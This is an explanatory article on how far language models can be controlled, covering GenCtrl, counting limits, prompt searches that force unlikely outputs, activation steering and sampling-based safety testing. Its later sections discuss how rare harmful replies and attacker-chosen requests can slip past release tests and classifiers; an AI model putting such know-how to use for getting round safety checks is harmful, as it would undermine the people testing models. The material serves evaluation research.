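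With the plain instruction, half the replies were wrong, but they missed by only about 1.4 words on average, so the models were clearly responding to the number. Like negative wording, the position of the number also affected accuracy. In a further test on nine models, putting the number at the end of a positive instruction cut the success rate from 54.9% to 36.7%.

The ranking of the models also depended on the wording. Claude Opus 4.8 came first with the plain instruction but fifth with "Use no word count except N", while DeepSeek V4 Pro rose from seventh to third. GenCtrl uses one wording for each task and prompting style, so its ranking might also change with different wording.

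These figures probably understate what the strongest models can do. Zhan and colleagues turned off GPT-5.5's reasoning, the text a model writes for itself before it answers, and capped replies at 120 tokens. A model that can write a draft, count the words and revise it has a much easier task.

An upper limit is also easier to follow than an exact number. *MA-Bench* (2026), a test of operational planning, required models to write briefs of no more than 3,000 words. Without the limit, GPT-6 Astra's briefs were three times as long, so the instruction strongly affected their length. The longer briefs also scored higher, 0.562 instead of 0.485, because they had room for more of the points the graders were looking for.

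### How far can a model count?

To write a text of an exact length, a model has to keep track of how much it has written. Dai and Fan (2026) of Stanford tested a simpler form of this ability in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*. They gave 205 models a row of identical letters separated by commas and asked how many letters there were. They started with one letter and added one each time.

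For each model, they estimated a counting capacity, the row length beyond which most of its answers are no longer exact. They fitted one success rate above 50% for shorter rows and another below 50% for longer rows, and chose the dividing point that made the observed answers most likely. Because the fit uses all the answers, a single mistake on a short row hardly affects the estimate.

The median capacity was 50 letters, and the highest was 627, for Claude Opus 4 with reasoning. Most models almost always answered correctly up to their limit, then failed within a narrow range. Beyond the limit, many wrong answers were round numbers, and some were off by exactly 100.

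| Model | Capacity, reasoning off | Capacity, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-4B | 20 | no such mode |
| Qwen3-8B | 25 | 28 |
| Qwen3-32B | 22 | 26 |
| Qwen3-235B | 45 | 43 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 618 | 622 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 158 | 156 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 179 | 132 |
| GPT-5.4 | 208 | 174 |
| GPT-5.5 | 105 | 96 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94 | 96 |

Larger models did better overall, with a correlation of 0.69 between capacity and number of parameters across the 103 models whose sizes are public. But Qwen3-32B did no better than Qwen3-8B, and some new models did much worse than the ones they replaced. The drop from Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.7 was far larger than the 20 to 30% by which repeated tests of one model can differ. Median capacity rose from 35 for the four models from 2023 to 56 for models released in 2026, while the median amount of text that the models could take in grew about 80-fold.

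In 77 models that Dai and Fan tested with and without reasoning, the median change was zero, although reasoning used a median of 224 times as many tokens. They think this is because a model can't usefully take notes when all the items are identical, since nothing ties a note such as "40 so far" to a particular letter in the row. Models can go further when the steps have names. Claude Sonnet 5 has a counting capacity of about 90, but it could follow a chain of roughly 300 links in which each word points to the next.

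GenCtrl's string-length task only goes up to ten characters. Gemma3-4B can count twenty letters when commas separate them, yet it didn't produce two of the lengths from every starting prompt. An inability to count to ten therefore probably doesn't fully explain the failures, although characters inside a token are harder to count than separate letters.

A small experiment by Dai and Fan tested something similar to GenCtrl's question about starting prompts. They put up to 20,000 tokens of neutral text before the counting task for an Opus-class Claude model, and every answer they checked stayed the same, including the first mistake. But when Claude Sonnet 5 was given a second task, following a chain of words placed before the letters, its capacity fell by a third.

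An earlier version of the study, *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability*, covered 126 model variants and concluded that all models lack open-ended logical generalization. Dai and Fan now claim only that counting may indicate how well a model keeps track of a long task, and say they haven't shown it to be necessary or sufficient for such work. They tested the models with all tools turned off. A model that can run a one-line program can count any number of letters exactly, so the limit matters less in products that let the model run code.

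### Which failures shrink with size?

Larger models improve most clearly in how much they change a text when asked. Miscalibration fell with size in both Qwen3 and the models Chang and colleagues tested, although in Qwen3 most of the drop came before 4B parameters. Coverage kept rising up to 14B, and nobody has shown at what size it stops rising.

Unrequested changes persisted in every model family that Chang and colleagues tested, but the newest of those models date from 2025. Trouble with exact numbers was still common in 2026 models that answered without reasoning first, and reasoning didn't usually help with counting identical items.

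The main failure described in the GenCtrl study is that some harmless openings make an output unreachable. This failure remains almost untested in large models, and it can't be detected from average success rates. Running the even/odd test on a frontier model would take only 122 short dialogues. If the model passed after all 61 openings, the tester could be 95% confident that it fails after fewer than 5% of openings of that kind. Lowering that limit to one in a thousand would take about 3,000 openings.

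## Would other prompts or other methods reach the missing outputs?

Other prompts would probably reach many of the outputs the language models missed. Cheng and colleagues used a few fixed requests, and a user who asks differently may get something those requests never produced. In a 2023 study of three language models, an automated search took the plausible next tokens in a text and, for most of them, found a prompt of up to ten tokens that made the model write that token. Developers can also change the numbers inside a model while it runs. This has reduced toxic language and raised scores on a truthfulness test, but it doesn't guarantee any particular output. The GenCtrl experiments didn't try it.

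### What a plain request can't rule out

Each language task in the study used one wording per prompting style, one correction template and one set of openings. A model that never wrote a nine-character string after "Good morning!" in these tests might still write one if prompted differently.

Allowing more kinds of message can add values to a reachable set but can't remove any. One success with a new prompt therefore proves that a value is reachable, but failures don't prove it unreachable unless the tester has tried every message or has a mathematical argument about the model.

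Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B missed some formality scores when the prompt had no worked examples, but produced them when it included five. The models could therefore already produce those scores, and whether they did depended on the prompt.

Cheng and colleagues also checked by hand that formality scores of 0 and 1 are "reachable with some input". They don't name a model or an opening in their footnote, so they may only mean that the classifier gives each score to some text. The check also covers only the two ends of the scale.

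If every possible message counts, however, reachability becomes almost trivial, because the user can supply the output. A user who needs nine characters can write "Repeat this word: chocolate", and a model that can copy will comply. Vafa and colleagues prevented this by not allowing prompts to include words from the target headline. Plain requests are therefore a reasonable way to measure what people get when they simply ask, but a poor way to find out what a determined user could get.

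### Can a user steer a chatbot anywhere?

Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues (2023) asked in *Taming AI Bots* whether the right prompts could bring a chatbot to any state. They concluded that this is possible in principle, under assumptions they could not fully test.

Nearly all possible token sequences are gibberish, so they consider only "meaningful" sentences, which are those someone could assemble from pieces of text on the internet. A meaning is a group of sentences that a given classifier treats as equivalent. They call a model controllable if, for every meaningful sentence, some starting input makes the model almost certain to produce it.

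Soatto and colleagues' definition differs from GenCtrl's in two ways. GenCtrl counts an output that appears with a probability of only 5%, but requires it to be reachable from nearly every starting prompt. Soatto and colleagues require near certainty, but from only one suitable start. For conversations, they add a stricter definition, in which the user must be able to bring the last ℓ tokens of the context to any chosen values, whatever the context was before.

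They prove two theorems about this stricter kind of control:

- *A necessary condition.* If the last ℓ tokens are controllable, then for any fixed choice of the latest ℓ − 2 tokens, the model can write every token in its vocabulary next, given suitable earlier text.
- *A sufficient condition.* The last ℓ tokens are controllable if changing one particular token in the context, with all the others fixed, always changes the model's next token, and the possible changes together produce the whole vocabulary.

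Real models don't meet the sufficient condition. For example, after "The capital of France is", a model will usually write "Paris" whether the first word is "The" or "the". A model could still be controllable without meeting the condition, but the theorem can't prove that it is.

The argument for real chatbots therefore depends on an assumption. Soatto and colleagues suppose that a well-trained model's inputs and outputs correspond nearly one to one when compared by meaning rather than exact wording, so a user can find a prompt for each meaning. They call this "the most fragile element of our analysis" and write that testing it would require experiments too large to run.

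Their own experiments instead tested whether language models can judge complete sentences as people do. On one set of human preferences, Alpaca-7B chose the preferred answer 68.9% of the time. Always giving the same verdict would have scored 57.3%, and a model trained for the purpose scored 76.7%.

The GenCtrl results don't refute this work, because a user who can write anything has far more control than one who can only fill in a number. But the work doesn't show that the missing outputs are reachable either, because nobody has shown that the postulate holds for the models in the GenCtrl study.

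*Observability of Latent States in Generative AI Models* (Liu, Soatto and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the same group, examines the companion question of whether a model's outputs reveal its internal state. If they don't, the state can change without the user noticing.

### How far can ten tokens move a model?

In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) tested whether prompts could control real models. They took passages from Wikipedia, chose a target next token for each, and searched for a short prompt to put before the passage that would make the model produce that token. They used greedy decoding.

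Their definition of a reachable set is close to the one in GenCtrl, except that an output y is an exact text instead of a measured value. A model is output controllable if every possible sequence of tokens is reachable from every text. Since nobody can check that, they also define a measurable version. A model is k-ε controllable on a collection of texts and targets if

Pr{ y ∉ Rᵏ(x₀) } ≤ ε

where Rᵏ(x₀) contains the outputs reachable from the text x₀ with prompts of at most k tokens. In other words, short prompts fail for at most a share ε of the pairs.

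An automated search tried many prompts and kept improving the best ones. The table shows how often it succeeded with ten tokens or fewer.

| Target for the next token | Models | Share reached |
|---|---|---|
| the token that really came next | Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b, Llama-7b | over 97% |
| one of the model's 75 likeliest tokens | Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b, Llama-7b | over 85% |
| drawn evenly from likeliest to least likely | Falcon-7b | 46% |

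The first row comes from 5,000 passages of 8 to 32 tokens, and the second from 25 passages with 75 targets each. In some cases, a prompt of four tokens or fewer made one of the least likely continuations the most likely. Among the targets in the last row that the search reached, unlikely tokens did not need longer prompts than likely ones. A model's probabilities are therefore a poor guide to what prompts can't make it write.

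These figures are lower limits, because the search may have missed prompts that work. They support the view that many of the outputs missing from the GenCtrl results are reachable. An odd number such as 7 can be a single token, so a suitable prompt might well produce one after an opening where the plain request failed. But Bhargava and colleagues tested older models and tried to control only the next token. They left longer outputs and conversations to future work.

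The prompt's position also matters. A developer can put hidden instructions before a conversation, as in those experiments, but a user who has already typed "Any plans today?" can only add text after it.

The two studies also summarise failures differently. In the invented even/odd example, coverage is 0, but only two of the 122 pairs of openings and parities fail, so ε is 1.6%, an excellent score.

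### When no short prompt can work

A failed search doesn't show that an output is impossible, but Bhargava and colleagues prove that some outputs are impossible for self-attention, the part of a language model that passes information between tokens.

Self-attention gives each token a new vector (a list of numbers) by taking a weighted average of vectors computed from all the tokens. Suppose the text is fixed and the user may add k prompt tokens. For token i of the text, let gᵢ be the total weight of the fixed text and D the total weight of the text and prompt together.

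Without a prompt, token i's output vector would have one part in the direction of the desired output and another, of length b, at right angles to that direction. Adding a prompt shrinks the perpendicular part to length (gᵢ/D)b, and the prompt's own contribution must cancel what remains.

That contribution has a maximum size. Each prompt token has weight at most e^α and a vector of length at most σᵥMᵤ, so k of them contribute at most k e^α σᵥMᵤ/D. The factor D appears on both sides and drops out. The desired output is therefore unreachable if, for any token i,

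b > kγᵢ, where γᵢ = e^α σᵥMᵤ/gᵢ

Here Mᵤ is the maximum length of a prompt token's input vector, and σᵥ is the largest factor by which the layer can stretch a vector when computing the vectors it averages. α limits how strongly a text token can attend to a prompt token, and depends on the layer's other weights and the lengths of the input vectors.

For example, if b is 3.2 and γᵢ is 0.5, no prompt of six tokens or fewer can produce the output, because 6 × 0.5 is only 3. With seven tokens the limit is 3.5, so the theorem no longer rules the output out, but a prompt that produces it may still not exist.

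The theorem covers one attention layer, while a language model has many, with other operations between them. It also rules out less as prompts get longer. Neither the theorem nor the GenCtrl tests can show whether any prompt would get SmolLM3-3B to write an odd number after a particular greeting.

### Was GenCtrl the first formal account?

In both the January preprint and the conference version, Cheng and colleagues write that, to the best of their knowledge, their framework provides the "first formal language to characterize the operational boundaries of generative model control".

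Taken literally, the claim is wrong for language models. In May 2023, Soatto and colleagues had already claimed to be the first to formally define and characterise the controllability of these models. That October, Bhargava and colleagues defined reachable sets and controllability from every starting text, and named Soatto and colleagues' paper as the only earlier work they knew of.

Cheng and colleagues cite Soatto and colleagues as an example of recent theory that often rests on impractical assumptions. That objection is fair, given the untested postulate, but it doesn't make the earlier definitions less formal. Neither version of GenCtrl cites Bhargava and colleagues, which is surprising because the current version of an earlier paper by Cheng and Amo Alonso lists the Bhargava group's work among research on prompting.

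A narrower claim would hold up better against the two 2023 papers. Unlike either of them, GenCtrl covers measured properties such as length or formality, gives sampling guarantees that need no access to the model's internals, defines partial control in a way that allows control to fail from some openings, and applies the same definitions to image generators.

### Steering a model from the inside

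Activation steering changes a model's activations, the thousands of numbers that each layer produces as the model processes and generates text. Many methods add the same amount to an activation every time, such as the difference between its averages on polite and rude sentences.

Four of GenCtrl's authors had earlier helped develop a more careful version, Activation Transport. *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations* (Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues, 2024) points out that a constant shift corrects the average activation but not the spread. Suppose an activation takes the values 2, 4 and 6 on rude sentences and 9, 10 and 11 on polite ones. Adding the difference in averages, 6, to the rude values gives 8, 10 and 12. Both 8 and 12 are outside the range for polite sentences, and a model may behave unpredictably when its activations take unfamiliar values.

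Their main method, Linear-AcT, sorts both sets of values and fits a straight line from one to the other:

T(a) = ωa + β

In the example, ω is 0.5 and β is 8, so 2, 4 and 6 become exactly 9, 10 and 11. Developers need a few hundred example sentences to fit these lines. They fit the lines one layer at a time, because a change in one layer affects the activations in the next.

A setting λ between 0 and 1 determines how far each activation moves:

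T(a, λ) = (1 − λ)a + λT(a)

At λ = 0 the activation stays the same, and at λ = 1 it moves all the way. If λ = 1 would move an activation from 2 to 9, λ = 0.5 moves it halfway, to 5.5.

Apple's *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations* compares activation transport with older methods on prompts that tend to produce toxic language. Two of those older methods, ActAdd and ITI-c, shift activations by a constant amount.

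| Method | Gemma-2-2B: best strength | Gemma-2-2B: toxicity falls by a factor of | Llama-3-8B: best strength | Llama-3-8B: toxicity falls by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ActAdd | 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| ITI-c | 8.0 | 5.6 | 3.0 | 3.6 |
| Linear-AcT | 1.0 | 7.5 | 1.0 | 4.3 |

Linear-AcT worked best at full strength on both models, whereas ITI-c needed a different setting for each, so a developer can apply Linear-AcT to a new model with less trial and error. But even the best result left about 13% of the original toxicity on Gemma-2-2B and 23% on Llama-3-8B.

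Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 53.1% to 51.3% for Gemma-2-2B and from 65.3% to 64.5% for Llama-3-8B. ITI-c lowered the scores less on both models.

Apple also describes a "4.9x and 7.5x increase" in truthfulness, but its table shows accuracy on a multiple-choice test rising from 21.05% to 26.00% for Gemma-2-2B and from 25.46% to 33.22% for Llama-3-8B. These are gains of about 5 and 8 percentage points, or factors of about 1.2 and 1.3.

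The method also works on image generators, where developers can use it to add a style such as watercolour gradually or to remove an unwanted object. A prompt that asks for no pink elephant often produces one, but Linear-AcT can suppress it after learning from pairs of prompts with and without the elephant. This is still far from making a generator draw exactly seven apples, because the examples teach it to show more or less of something rather than a specific number.

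### A guarantee about activations

Cheng and Amo Alonso (2024), in *LiSeCo*, distinguish steering, which pushes a model toward a result without guaranteeing it, from control, which keeps the model within stated limits. By these definitions, Activation Transport is steering. Their own method controls the activations, though not necessarily the text. They first presented it in 2024, with the linguist Marco Baroni, in *Linearly controlled language generation with performative guarantees*.

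The developer first trains a simple classifier, called a probe, for each layer. The probe converts a weighted sum of the activations, wᵀx, into a score for a property such as toxicity. The developer then chooses a range of allowed scores. While the model writes, the software checks the score at each chosen layer and changes the activations only if the score is outside the range. It makes the smallest change that brings the score back to the nearest limit.

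Geometrically, the limit is a flat boundary, and the shortest way to it is a straight line at right angles. If c is the value of the weighted sum at the boundary, the change is

θ = (c − wᵀx) w / ‖w‖²

For instance, if w is (3, 4), the current sum is 10 and the limit is 5, the change is (−0.6, −0.8). This has length 1 and lowers the sum to 5.

The method guarantees that the adjusted activations satisfy the probe. The text may still be toxic if the probe is wrong, or if later layers undo the change. Cheng and Amo Alonso acknowledge that extending the guarantee to the text requires rigid assumptions, and they call controlling model behaviour an open problem. They report that the method steered the text effectively and preserved its quality in tests on toxicity, sentiment and the choice between English and Spanish.

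They criticise other methods for intervening even when the text already meets the goal. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, a later paper by Apple researchers that Apple published in September 2026, addresses the same problem. According to the paper, most existing methods treat all inputs alike and make the model worse when it needs no steering. Its framework decides when to intervene separately from how, and works with different steering methods.

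### Would steering fill the gaps?

A tester could use the GenCtrl method to answer this, since its definitions also cover activation steering. They could replace the typed percentage in the formality task with the setting λ, keep the rest of the prompt the same, and measure the formality of each reply. With greedy decoding, testing 101 settings from 0 to 1 on the same 61 openings would require 6,161 single-turn replies per model, about half the number of dialogues in the original test.

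Steering might well raise coverage. A continuous setting can produce many more distinct replies than the ten possible requests for string length. Steering also doesn't depend on the model interpreting "25.65% formal" correctly.

However, steering could raise coverage by damaging the text. Strong steering can make a model ramble or repeat itself, and garbled replies might happen to have the missing lengths or formality scores. The tester would also have to measure text quality.

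Calibration would be a separate problem, because setting λ to 0.5 moves each activation halfway but doesn't necessarily give the reply a formality score of 0.5. The same setting might also give different scores after different openings, which would make a table for converting λ to formality scores unreliable.

Steering also requires access to the model's activations, which people who use a model through a chat window don't have. They can reach a missing output only with a better prompt.

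## How could the toolkit be used to test a model before release?

A developer could use the GenCtrl software to check a model for unwanted outputs before release, provided those outputs are fairly common. Ruling out a harm that appears once in a million replies would take about 3.7 million dialogues from each starting prompt. Even then, the result would apply only to the kinds of request tested and the readout used to score the replies.

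### What the tester supplies and gets back

The toolkit is a Python package built on PyTorch, a common library for running neural networks. The tester chooses a model, a readout and the limits of the measured scale, then supplies one distribution of starting prompts and another of requests and feedback. The model can come from the tester's own computer or from Hugging Face, which hosts models online. Cheng and colleagues' sample program runs Gemma3-4B for five turns and uses a text classifier to score its replies from 0 to 1.

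The tester also sets p, δ, α and, for continuous measures, the tolerance γ. The sample program doesn't set γ, so anyone who needs a particular tolerance should check which value the package uses.

A second theorem in the paper gives the number of starting prompts, k:

k ≥ log(ε δ_C) / log(1 − α)

Here ε limits the error from values that wrongly stay in the controllable set, and δ_C is the accepted chance of exceeding that limit. The formula works because a value that fewer than 90% of openings allow is unlikely to stay in the set after many openings are tested. With 61 openings, the chance that it stays is below 0.9⁶¹, or about 0.16%.

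The tester only has to choose one overall δ. The package tries 62,500 ways of dividing it between errors from too few starting prompts and errors from too few dialogues, and picks the one that needs the fewest dialogues in total. For formality, the result was 61 starting prompts with 204 dialogues each. The total can rise to about 10 million dialogues when α and p are both near 0.001.

The toolkit returns the estimated sets and every sampled dialogue, including the requests, replies and measured values. The dialogues may be the most useful part for a release test, because a developer can see which requests led to a bad reply.

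### The toxicity example

Cheng and colleagues give an invented example of such a test. A tester has a classifier for toxic language and wants to know whether prompts can bring a model's toxicity score to any value from 0 to 0.4. The tester accepts an error of γ = 0.05, which divides the range into 8 bins, and ignores any bin with a probability below p = 0.001. The test's hypothesis is that the model can reach the whole range, and setting δ = 0.05 limits the chance of rejecting it when it is true.

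Theorem 1 then gives the number of replies:

m ≥ ln(0.05/8) / ln(1 − 0.001) = −5.0752 / −0.0010005 = 5,072.6

The tester therefore needs 5,073 replies. Both versions of the paper give 2,204, the result of using a base-10 logarithm in the numerator and a natural logarithm in the denominator. Both logarithms must have the same base. With 2,204 replies, the theorem's limit on the chance of missing a bin is 8 × 0.999²²⁰⁴, or 88%, instead of 5%.

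In the example, the estimate covers scores from 0 to 0.07 and from 0.5 to 0.8. The tester rejects the hypothesis because the model never produced most of the scores between 0.07 and 0.4.

Most developers would want to know something else. A model that always wrote harmless text would also fail this test because it would never produce a score of 0.3, while one that produced every score from 0 to 1 would pass, even though some of its replies would be extremely toxic. A developer who wants toxicity to stay below 0.4 should worry about replies that score between 0.5 and 0.8, but those replies don't affect the result.

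### When the goal is to make an output unreachable

In a safety test, the developer wants the reachable set to contain no harmful outputs, whereas in the study's own experiments a larger set was better.

Theorem 1 suits this purpose well, because it limits how likely a harmful reply can be when none appears in enough dialogues.

A safety tester should combine the reachable sets rather than look at the controllable set, so that a harmful reply after any opening counts. If a model wrote something harmful after 60 of 61 openings, the controllable set would not include "harmful" because of the one opening where it didn't.

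The result also depends on which turn is tested, because the reachable set for turn five can leave out a harmful reply that appeared at turn two. To catch it, the tester could score each dialogue by its worst reply.

### The cost of rare harms

In the simplest safety test, the tester sorts replies into two bins, safe and unsafe. The table shows how many dialogues Theorem 1 requires for this test from one starting prompt, with δ = 0.05. The last column shows the average number of unsafe replies per million from a model with exactly that probability.

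| Probability of an unsafe reply (p) | Dialogues needed | Unsafe replies per million |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (the study's setting) | 72 | 50,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,688 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 36,887 | 100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 368,887 | 10 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,688,878 | 1 |

Repeating the last test from 61 starting prompts would take 225 million dialogues. A tester who only wants to avoid missing the unsafe bin can set N to 1 in the formula, but this lowers the number of dialogues per starting prompt only from about 3.7 million to about 3.0 million.

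With two bins and no unsafe replies, Theorem 1 gives the same limit as the Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard statistical method for estimating a probability from a count. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) applies that interval to harmful replies. The interval also uses the number of unsafe replies, whereas a reachable set contains "unsafe" whether one reply in a million was unsafe or half of them were.

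A model that seems safe can still give harmful replies on rare occasions. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), Angell, Singhal and colleagues gave five small models 313 harmful requests. Under greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of them. When the researchers drew 10,000 random replies to each request, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74.0%. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. A release test with greedy decoding could therefore miss most of the requests that would eventually draw a harmful reply from a product with random decoding.

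According to *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), plain sampling is computationally infeasible for probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Researchers have tried several ways around this:

- Angell and colleagues sample from an altered version of the model that produces harmful text more often, then correct for the alteration. They can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 replies, but the result is an estimate without a guarantee.
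- Nazeri and colleagues search for harmful replies and add up the exact probabilities that the model gives them. The sum can't exceed the true probability of harm, so it can prove that a model is at least that dangerous, but never that it is safe.
- Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate how likely each of many test requests is to produce a given behaviour. The highest of these probabilities grows predictably with the number of requests, which allows forecasts for up to about 1,000 times as many requests as in the test.

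The first two methods need access to the model's internal workings or its token probabilities. A developer testing its own model has both, but an outside tester may not.

### Testing several attributes at once

A developer may want to know whether a model can produce text that is both formal and short, or both helpful and free of insults. Theorem 1 allows testing for such combinations, but each added attribute multiplies the number of bins. Two attributes with 10 bins each give 100 combined bins, and three give 1,000.

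Testing more attributes takes more dialogues, mostly because p has to fall as the number of bins, N, rises. If δ is 0.05 and p is 1/N, the share each bin would get under an even spread, one attribute takes 51 dialogues, two take 757, three take 9,899 and four take 122,055.

Cheng and colleagues point out that the actual number of combinations is usually smaller, because attributes tend to vary together. For example, if a model's formal replies are always long, the bins for short formal text stay empty. But the tester doesn't know beforehand which bins will be empty. The researchers acknowledge that the method scales badly when the reachable set is complex and the tester wants high precision.

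As a workaround, the authors recommend dividing the space of possible replies into a few regions, such as safe and unsafe. The tester could label a reply unsafe if it is toxic, reveals private information or gives dangerous instructions. The test would then need 3,688 dialogues at p = 0.001, however many attributes the label combined.

For safety testing, two bins (safe and unsafe) also give a stronger result than many. If a tester divides harmful replies into 12 bins and shows that each has a probability below 0.1%, together they could still make up nearly 1.2% of replies. With a single unsafe bin, the 0.1% limit applies to the total. But a single bin doesn't identify the kind of harm, so the tester has to read the saved dialogues to find out.

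### What a passed test certifies

Suppose a developer runs 3,688 random dialogues from one opening and the classifier marks none of the final replies as unsafe. The developer can be 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 such dialogues would end in a reply the classifier marks as unsafe. The result applies only to that model, opening, decoding method and distribution of requests.

Angell and colleagues found that rewording a prompt, even with no hostile intent, could change the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. Decoding settings can also affect the result. In one example from Nazeri and colleagues, a model produced no harmful replies to a prompt at a temperature of 0.7, but four at a temperature of 1.0.

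Attackers are a harder problem because they don't choose requests at random. Suppose one request in ten million reliably gets a harmful reply. A test with 3.7 million random requests would miss it about 69% of the time, but an attacker who found it could use it every time. The tester can add known attacks to the input distribution, but this gives no assurance about undiscovered ones.

A test can also miss rare openings that make a model unsafe. If one in 1,000 openings does this, a test with 61 openings has about a 94% chance of including none of them.

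The readout can flag safe replies as unsafe or miss harmful ones. A classifier that wrongly flags one safe reply in 100,000 would raise about 37 false alarms in 3.7 million replies, and just one is enough to put "unsafe" in the reachable set. People can check 37 replies by hand, but missed harms are harder to find because they are among millions of replies marked safe. If the classifier never recognises a kind of harm, passing the test provides no evidence about that harm.

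A tester might check an automatic judge the way Fan, Cheng and colleagues did in *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026). They used GPT-5-nano to label about 1.4 million replies from steered models, and had three people label a random sample of 600. Agreement with the human labels was 0.83 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A sample of 600 can show that a judge is generally reliable, but it is far too small to detect mistakes that happen once in a million replies.

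If the model fails, the developer would need other methods to find the cause, and a new test after any fix.

### Proposed uses and adoption so far

Cheng and colleagues foresee four uses in safety and compliance: comparing methods of control, estimating what a model can produce under adversarial inputs, enforcing controllability during training, and informing policy and deployment. They mention these in one sentence of the conclusion and don't test any of them.

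Comparing methods of control looks like the most practical use. A developer could run the same openings and readout with two system prompts, or with and without activation steering, and see which leaves fewer unsafe outputs. Enforcing controllability during training would be much harder, because the formality test took 12,444 dialogues for one model and a coverage score doesn't show how to change the model's parameters.

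A compliance rule that required only "95% confidence" would be too vague, because a developer could pass by choosing easy requests or a high p. The rule would have to specify the requests, p, the openings, the decoding method and the readout. It would also have to name the type of guarantee, because *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* warns that closely related sampling methods differ subtly in what their guarantees mean.

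Nobody seems to have published a replication or extension of GenCtrl, or a release test based on it, since January 2026. Research on the same problem has continued with other tools. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) introduced SteerEval, a benchmark for prompting and activation steering that runs on a different open-source package, EasyEdit2. SteerEval also checks whether replies remain fluent and follow instructions.

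Three of GenCtrl's authors, Suau, Zappella and Rodríguez, also worked on *HyperTransport* (Maiorca, Gualdoni and colleagues, 2026), which presents a new method for steering image generators. The team tested it on DMD2, one of the models in the GenCtrl study, and on one other generator. They evaluated it with automatic image–text matching scores, an AI judge and a user study. In direct comparisons, people and the AI judge chose the method's pictures about twice as often as those made by prompting alone.
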